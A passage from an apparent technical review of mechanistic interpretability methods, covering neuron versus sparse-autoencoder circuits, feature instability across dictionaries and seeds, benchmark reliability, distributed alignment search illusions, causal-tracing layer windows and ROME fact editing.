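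A later linear map can destroy the alignment. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and its column of $W_{out}$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output, and a circuit that included one neuron must now include four output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 activations and 4,096 outputs, so one neuron can affect thousands of entries, and each entry combines thousands of neurons. The alignment would remain only if $W_{out}$ sent each neuron to very few entries.

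### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this explains the poor results for neurons. They used the four subject-verb agreement datasets from the 2024 study, finding each circuit with 300 sentence pairs and testing it on 40 others. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They measured the logit difference between the two verb forms.

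They scored each candidate part, kept the highest-scoring ones and mean-ablated all others of the same kind. They calculated faithfulness with the baseline-corrected formula that MIB also uses. They also measured completeness by applying the same formula to the model with only the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because the model cannot do the task without it.

To rank the parts, they first used integrated gradients, as the 2024 study had done. If a part has activation $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on the other one, its score is

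$$(v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. This is the change in activation times the average slope over $n$ steps between the two values, with $n = 10$ here. Ranked this way, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. SAE features still needed somewhat fewer parts.

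That remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to an attribution method called RelP. It computes a single slope, but in a simplified copy of the model:

1. Run the model on the sentence as usual.
2. Treat the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation steps and the nonlinear factor in each MLP as constants fixed at their values on that sentence.
3. Compute the slope of the logit difference with respect to each part, and multiply it by the change in activation.

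Llama's MLPs multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, so adding up input times slope for both counts their product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but the sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP corrects this by halving the slope at each such multiplication, so that the scores add up to the right total.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features. RelP also improved the results for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but it helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. RelP uses a simplified copy of the model only to rank the parts. The final test uses the original model, so errors in the approximation can't inflate the score.

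The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs seems robust. It held when the researchers ranked parts without paired sentences, when they used zero instead of mean ablation, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. MLP activation scores were also more spread out, with more outliers, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. RelP's advantage may be more specific to small parts, since RelP was no better on average than plain attribution patching on a benchmark for circuits of whole heads and MLPs.

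The claim that neuron circuits are not sparse thus depended on two choices that had little to do with how the models work. First, the 1,500 "neurons" in Pythia-70M were entries of vectors without a privileged basis, so rotating the residual stream could change that number without changing what the model does. Second, integrated gradients ranked even the true neurons less well than RelP did. The correction may not be equally large in every model. Arora and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma models, and they suggest that the multiplication in these models' MLPs, which Pythia's MLPs lack, may have made neurons sparser.

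The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. When the candidates are MLP neurons, the test leaves attention running, but attention has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb in a sentence that begins "The secretaries near the cars".

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Neurons are part of the model, but an SAE's features depend on training choices, starting with how many features its dictionary should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary only adds detail. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

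If adding a feature from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstructions, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstructions get worse, the smaller SAE is now representing the same thing twice. The added feature's cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's features, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, predicts fairly well which will happen. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstructions.

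By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, or 43%, had no counterpart in the smallest one. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The share depends on the similarity cutoff. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead of 0.7, based on where adding features stopped helping.

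Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just one. The sparsity term rewards this even though the new features contain no new information.

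Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave much of the features unexplained.

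"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary size yields a complete list of basic features and recommends choosing the size by task. Anyone who claims that a model has "a feature for Einstein" should therefore specify which dictionary the feature came from.

### The same dictionary, trained twice

Even with the size fixed, two SAEs can differ because their weights started from different random values. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their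 seed. All of the following figures count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least about 0.7, though the matching rules differ in other details:

| Source | Model | SAE | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 features | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 features | 42% |
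| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 features | 30% |

Part of this range comes from the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs share more features with each other than TopK SAEs do, and that this overlap falls with larger dictionaries and rises with longer training. The share of an SAE's features that appeared in no other SAE fell slowly as more were trained, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. Some of these features had good descriptions, so a single training run probably misses features that researchers would want to know about.

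The features that fail to reappear seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They deleted features from the SAE's copy and let the model continue from what remained. Deleting stable features damaged the copy and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so deleting more of them made the comparison fairer. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

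Taken together, however, the unstable features of one SAE span almost the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not simply noise. They are like two sets of axes drawn at different angles on the same sheet of paper. Whether a finding reproduces can therefore depend on whether the unit is a single feature or the space that a group of features spans.

### What counts as a good dictionary?

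Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it copies activations with few active features. A common measure is recovered loss. One replaces the model's activations with the SAE's copy, lets the model predict the next token, and computes

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the copy, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. Like baseline-corrected faithfulness, the score depends on how bad the baseline is. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the copy 3.3 and the loss with zeros 13, the SAE recovers 97%. If average activations serve as the baseline and give a loss of 8, the same SAE recovers 94%. For the smallest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained, the two versions gave 91.5% and 87.6%.

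A useless dictionary can score perfectly on sparsity and loss recovered. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) imagine a dictionary with infinitely many features, only one of which is active at a time. It could store a separate feature for every activation vector and so copy each vector exactly. It would be as sparse as possible and recover all of the loss, but it would explain nothing because it is just a list of the vectors.

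Real SAEs show a milder version of the problem. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven types. At high sparsity, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best. Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries running from general to specific features, were slightly worse at reconstruction but led on five of the eight measures, including several that test how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. As dictionaries grew, recovered loss improved for every type, but most types got worse at separating concepts.

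One reason is feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on some S words because a more specific feature activates instead, which reduces the number of active features without making reconstruction worse. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that SAEs trained directly to preserve the model's predictions had loss scores comparable to those of other SAEs, but did notably worse on absorption and several other SAEBench measures.

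The alternative measures also have problems. Chanin (2026) checked six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Both delete the features most closely tied to a concept and check whether a classifier loses that concept and nothing else. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as SAEs were trained longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Most of the other measures could not reliably separate similar SAEs, and for several of them, the best-scoring of four Matryoshka variants changed with the training seed.

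Some of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs perform better comes from the two measures that Chanin rejects, so their advantage is less certain than it seemed in 2025. But the measures agree moderately when the SAEs are very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 when they are similar. Reconstruction is still a poor guide to how well an SAE will do on other tasks.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

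SAEs can also look good or bad depending on the job. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested them on two uses, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, a method had to recognise text about a concept. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers, and another language model graded the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. These are averages over the four layers:

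| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. A linear probe is a direction trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. The probe is nearly the best method for detection but worse than SAEs for steering, so neither test can replace the other.

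In the last two rows, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature using labelled examples instead of its published description. The SAE often had a suitable feature, but choosing by description selected the wrong one. Choosing features with labelled examples didn't improve steering, however.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this underrates SAEs. They labelled features with the tags that users had given to posts on question-and-answer forums, and kept only features that also seemed able to influence the output. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, though it stayed behind prompting. They selected the 50 best matches between features and labels for each forum and layer, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well. It doesn't show that an SAE will have a good one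 for any concept a researcher picks. (Pushing a model along a single direction can also mislead in ways that have nothing to do with SAEs.)

### Are the parts understandable?

The main reply to Arora and colleagues is that researchers trained SAEs to find parts a person can understand, not to make circuits sparse and faithful. A circuit can be small and faithful even if none of its parts make sense, so the tie between neurons and features on subject-verb agreement doesn't show which are easier to understand.

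The evidence from the neurons in these circuits is mixed. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the word before the verb activates in one direction on the English word "it" and in the opposite direction on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues interpret it as a neuron for singular nouns and pronouns, which would make sense for this task. But few readers would infer this from its automatic description, which mentions "it" and "may".

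The researchers had clearer results with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Weakening the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that some neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but the researchers chose these neurons by hand and left the other 234 unexplained. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

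The evidence that SAE features are easier to understand is weaker than it may seem. The crowdworkers in the 2024 study compared features with "neurons" in the broad sense, so their ratings have the same flaw as the circuit sizes. Automatic descriptions can also sound convincing when there is little to describe. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAE features can receive plausible descriptions even when the SAE is trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing.

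A fair test would have people judge MLP activations and SAE features from the same layers of the same model, without knowing which is which, and then use interventions to check whether each neuron or feature does what its description predicts. SAE features may well win, since superposition gives good reason to expect polysemantic neurons. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to ask, as Arora and colleagues do, that anyone proposing a new dictionary method compare it with MLP neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

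## Can a search over directions find a mechanism that is not there?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without a target. Researchers who already have a variable in mind, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, often search for its direction. They copy activations along a candidate direction from one prompt into another and use gradient descent to adjust the direction until the output changes as it should when the variable changes. The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023.

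Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a search over directions can succeed in a part of the model that contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. A successful search therefore may not show where the model stores the variable.

### Two idle neurons

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one changes the activation only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

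Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 holds a label, +1 or −1, but has an output weight of 0. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 1 but is always 0. The output is then 0 for both labels. Here is what happens when we patch from the −1 case into the +1 case:

| Patched part | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 0 |
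| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

For the last row, the dot product with $v$ is 1/√2 for the +1 case and −1/√2 for the −1 case. The difference is −√2. Multiplying it by $v$ gives (−1, −1), and adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). Patching the other way gives an output of +1. Anyone who ran only this patch would conclude that the layer passes the label on to the output, although in normal operation the label has no effect.

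Makelov and colleagues call a direction like neuron 1 causally disconnected and one like neuron 2 dormant. The patch reads a difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it onto the dormant one. If the two cases differ by $\Delta$ along the disconnected direction, and $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to it, the patch writes

$$\Delta \cos\alpha \sin\alpha$$

onto the dormant direction. This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals $\Delta/2$, so a search for the strongest effect will tend towards an equal mixture of the two.

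Real MLPs have many directions that could form such mixtures. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 2,304 more neurons than outputs, so at least that many dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. Some of these dimensions still carry information, because the MLP reads the residual stream. The MLP can also write to the stream in directions it never uses on a given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLPs that sit between two components that communicate through the stream.

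### The MLP between the heads

They looked for one in the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which receive from them a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP's activations and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how far the logit difference fell:

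| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Prompts on which the model gave the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside the MLP removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part, which has no effect at all when patched alone. The direction in the residual stream barely depends on its disconnected part. (No direction in the stream is disconnected from everything that comes later, so here the term covers whatever the three name movers' queries ignore.)

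Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The result also doesn't depend on using a single dimension. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. When the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts separately, so that differences in one couldn't affect the other, it fell by only 17%.

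The most telling experiment used an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on its activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had a stronger effect than the original direction. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's position between the two groups of heads.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues showed in 2023. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with an intervention along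 one direction, which again relied on a disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information and raise three main objections.

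The first is that the test for illusions can reject a correct answer. Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper with three neurons and an input $x$. Neuron 1 equals $x$ but has an output weight of 0, neuron 2 is always 0 and has a weight of 2, and neuron 3 equals $x$ and has a weight of 1, so the network copies its input through neuron 3. Patching neuron 3's value from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of neuron 3's direction, the output rose only to 1.8.

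In this calculation, Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part and used the remaining vector, which is shorter than 1, without rescaling it. They expected that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the effect even smaller, but the output then reaches 5 and neuron 3 passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. Because the network has only one output, that output depends on a single direction, and every candidate reduces to it once its disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The more general point behind the objection is sound, because a network's activations can also vary along directions that later parts don't use. A real mechanism can therefore have a disconnected part, which is suspicious only if the effect depends on it.

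The second objection concerns the measured quantity. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but the model gave the other name on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer. The average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.3, so the patch lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect but usually too small to change the top answer.

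Wu and colleagues' third objection is to the factual recall experiment, which fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than make the model return the other prompt's answer. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the IOI result, which held up on new sentences.

The two sides agree on most of the numbers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, interventions in the residual stream changed the answer on about 70% of prompts, and interventions in the MLP changed it on 4%. The two sides still dispute whether a pathway that is active only during an intervention is part of the network's mechanism. The two-neuron example can be described either way. If we use (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as axes instead of the two neurons, both new coordinates carry the label, and they contribute +½ and −½ times the label to the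 output. In these coordinates, the layer has two active pathways that always cancel unless the patch changes one of them.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and concede that the true explanation of a network is hard to define. They consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to happen in almost every MLP between communicating components. The result with the random MLP supports their view, since training can't have given that MLP a pair of pathways for name order. "Illusion" therefore seems a reasonable word when the direction is used to explain how GPT-2 normally solves the task. The direction still works for someone who only wants to control the model's output.

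### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activations before patching some of the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that limit. They worked with causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables and changing the matching parts of the network have the same effect. An alignment map $g$, which must be invertible, turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. An intervention then has three steps:

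1. Apply $g$ to the activations from both prompts.
2. Replace the coordinates of one variable in the base prompt with those from the source prompt.
3. Apply $g^{-1}$ and let the network continue.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

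- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of the map's power comes from the second assumption, that every input has its own activations, because this lets $g$ work like a lookup table. For an IOI sentence, $g$ could identify the sentence from its activations, compute the order of the names, and store that order in one coordinate while the others identify the sentence. Replacing the order coordinate creates a combination of coordinates that no real sentence produces, so $g^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation that makes the network give the required name. The map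 can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

When the five assumptions hold, a perfect map must exist, so its existence is not evidence about the network's mechanism. The theorem does not guarantee that a search will find the map, or that the map will work on new inputs. It also does not cover untrained networks, which fail the last assumption, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally.

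The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. The flexible maps were invertible neural networks trained on a million interventions. They reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights, though none of these models could do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

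A flexible map can also hide differences that a linear map would find. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to solve a logic task with one algorithm. With a linear map, that algorithm matched the second layer perfectly, while a different algorithm reached only about 75%. The two were almost indistinguishable with a flexible map.

The searches sometimes failed. In one task, a network had to compare four vectors, and no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first vector unchanged. The flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full set of 1.28 million. A perfect map may exist but be too complicated for the search to learn.

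### Ruling out a false match

**Limits on the map.** Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from acting as a lookup table, but linear directions can still mislead, as one did in GPT-2's MLP. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps imitate the variable researchers are looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one of its tasks, a more flexible kind of linear map let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. However, a strict limit can hide a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there were no known causal variables with non-linear representations in pretrained language models, though small recurrent networks do have such representations. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but their success doesn't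 prove that representations are linear, because the method assumes it.

The result of a held-out test can depend heavily on what researchers hold out. In their main IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences that could contain familiar names. When they used entirely new names, even the flexible maps failed on the untrained model but remained perfect on the trained one. This suggests that the maps for the untrained model had memorised something about the names. The same kind of test did not expose the direction in GPT-2's MLP, because a disconnected part can carry real information about name order that applies equally well to new sentences.

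If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction may be using a dormant pathway. This comparison takes little compute and would have immediately raised doubts about the MLP direction, but it can't distinguish a dormant pathway from two active ones that cancel. A stronger effect from the direction alone also isn't enough to reject that direction. In the residual stream, patching the DAS direction changed the answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the full patch, yet Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that this direction is genuine. They traced it to the S-inhibition heads that write it and found that it aligns closely with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78). They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position.

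Hewitt and Liang proposed **control tasks** in 2019 for probes trained on a model's activations. A probe that predicts parts of speech may be reading them from the activations, or it may have memorised the usual part of speech of each word. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech than one that scores 97% and 93%. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers applied the idea to causal abstraction in 2024. Control tasks should help expose maps that memorise. They would probably not catch the MLP direction, which depends on real information about name order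 and might well fail on random labels.

**Untrained models.** *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a method on random models or scrambled labels and checking that its results get worse. If an alignment map scores 100% on a model with random weights, the same score on a trained model gives no information about what training produced. But randomising the whole model could miss the problem with the direction found in GPT-2's MLP. That direction works because trained name-mover heads in later layers respond to name order, and a fully random model has no such heads. A search in a random model might therefore fail, and the MLP direction would then seem to pass the check. A better test of a claim about one component is to randomise only that component, as Makelov and colleagues did.

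## Does the answer change between heads, layers and groups of layers?

Intervening on a single direction can change a model's answer even when patching the whole component that contains it does not. Results also differ between heads, layers and groups of layers. A behaviour may survive the loss of any one head but not the loss of a whole layer, or it may seem to depend on a block of layers although no layer in the block has much effect alone. These differences depend largely on whether the parts can replace each other.

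### Two heads, four experiments

As with noising and denoising, the result depends on whether either of two parts is enough for the behaviour or the model needs both. If either of two heads is enough, ablating one changes nothing and ablating both destroys the behaviour. If the model needs both, ablating either one destroys it, so the two single effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

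The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is the interaction:

$$I(A, B) = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Here $E$ is the effect of intervening on the parts in brackets. For a larger group, one subtracts the single effects of all its members. With the full effect set to 1, the two cases look like this:

| Experiment | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
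| Ablate, either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate, both heads needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Restore in a corrupted run, either head is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Restore in a corrupted run, both heads needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A positive interaction is therefore a sign of redundancy when researchers ablate parts, but a sign of dependence when they restore them.

Ablating heads one at a time does not distinguish two fully redundant heads from two idle ones. Ablating larger groups would, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers therefore mostly test heads one at a time or group them in convenient ways, such as by layer.

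The interaction also depends on the measured quantity. If two parts each add 2 to the correct logit and together add 4, their interaction in logits is zero. The same two parts can still interact in probability. If the correct token starts at a probability of 0.1%, each part alone raises it by 0.6 percentage points and both together raise it by 5.1, about four times the sum of their separate effects. An interaction in probability is therefore weak evidence that two parts work together.

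### Windows of layers in factual recall

The best-known result from a group of layers is the peak in the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the subjects of 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations at one token position at a time. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the last subject token brought back 8.7 points.

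Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten neighbouring layers, separately for MLPs and attention. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP windows peaked at 6.6 points in the middle of the network, while that of the attention windows reached only 1.6.

Each point on such a curve is the joint effect of ten layers. Even if only one layer mattered, all ten windows containing it would show an effect, so the width of the peak is a poor guide to how many layers are involved.

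To see how much of the peak comes from the windows, Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time and added up the results. With a window of five, for example, the value for layer 4 is the sum of the single effects of layers 2 to 6. The single layers had only a weak peak, at layer 15. The windows had much higher peaks than the sums:

| Window size | Window peak divided by summed peak | Share of window peak missing from the sum |
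|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 | 29% |
| 5 layers | 1.75 | 43% |
| 10 layers | 1.59 | 37% |

These figures come from corrupting with noise and measuring probability, as Meng and colleagues did, so the curve of the softmax may account for part of the excess. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Zhang and Nanda tried different window sizes, corruptions and measured quantities, and typically found window peaks at least 20% higher than the sums.

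Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers can have a larger effect than patching single layers. First, after a patch at layer 10 alone, layers 11 and 12 still read a stream that carries the corrupted subject, and their outputs may counteract the patch. Patching all three layers together overwrites those outputs too. Second, several layers may jointly perform a step, such as a large boost to the right answer, that none of them can perform alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

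These results don't refute the claim that the middle MLPs help recall facts as a group, but they do count against reading the peak as the one layer where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs each add some information about the subject, and conjectured that any of these layers could equally well store a given fact, so they did not quite claim a single location either. If they are right, we would expect single-layer effects to be weak.

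### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues also used their tracing results to decide which MLP layer to edit with ROME, their method for changing a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing really identifies the best layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows, using windows of five layers, and had ROME insert a false answer for each fact at various layers. They then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explains:

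| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer is edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing result for a fact adds almost nothing to a prediction of how successful an edit will be. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

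The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, such as whether the edit also works on paraphrases, so these near-maximum scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

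The result could also have come from a mismatch in the number of layers, since tracing restored five and ROME edits one. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with two methods that edit five layers at once, and tracing predicted editing success no better. They also tried editing tasks that were more like tracing. In the most similar one, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Tracing was most useful there, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did.

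They explain the puzzle by saying that tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could store a fact. It would also explain why a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit.

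Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on short English prompts, so their results may not hold for much larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

Researchers still use ten-layer windows to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing experiments on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, where the effects of blocking the MLPs and blocking attention differ most. It also compares eight bands of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, that direct comparison is a better reason to choose a band than the tracing results are.

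### When later layers compensate

In the toy example, both redundant heads are always active. In a real model, the second part may contribute more only after the first is removed, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family.

They compared two ways of measuring what an attention layer does for the logit of the model's top answer. For the direct effect, one replaces the layer's output but holds all later layers at their normal values, so the change reaches the logits only through the residual stream. For the total effect, one lets the later layers respond, as in an ordinary ablation. If the final rescaling of the stream is held fixed,

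$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation}$$

where the compensation is the change in what all later layers write towards that answer.

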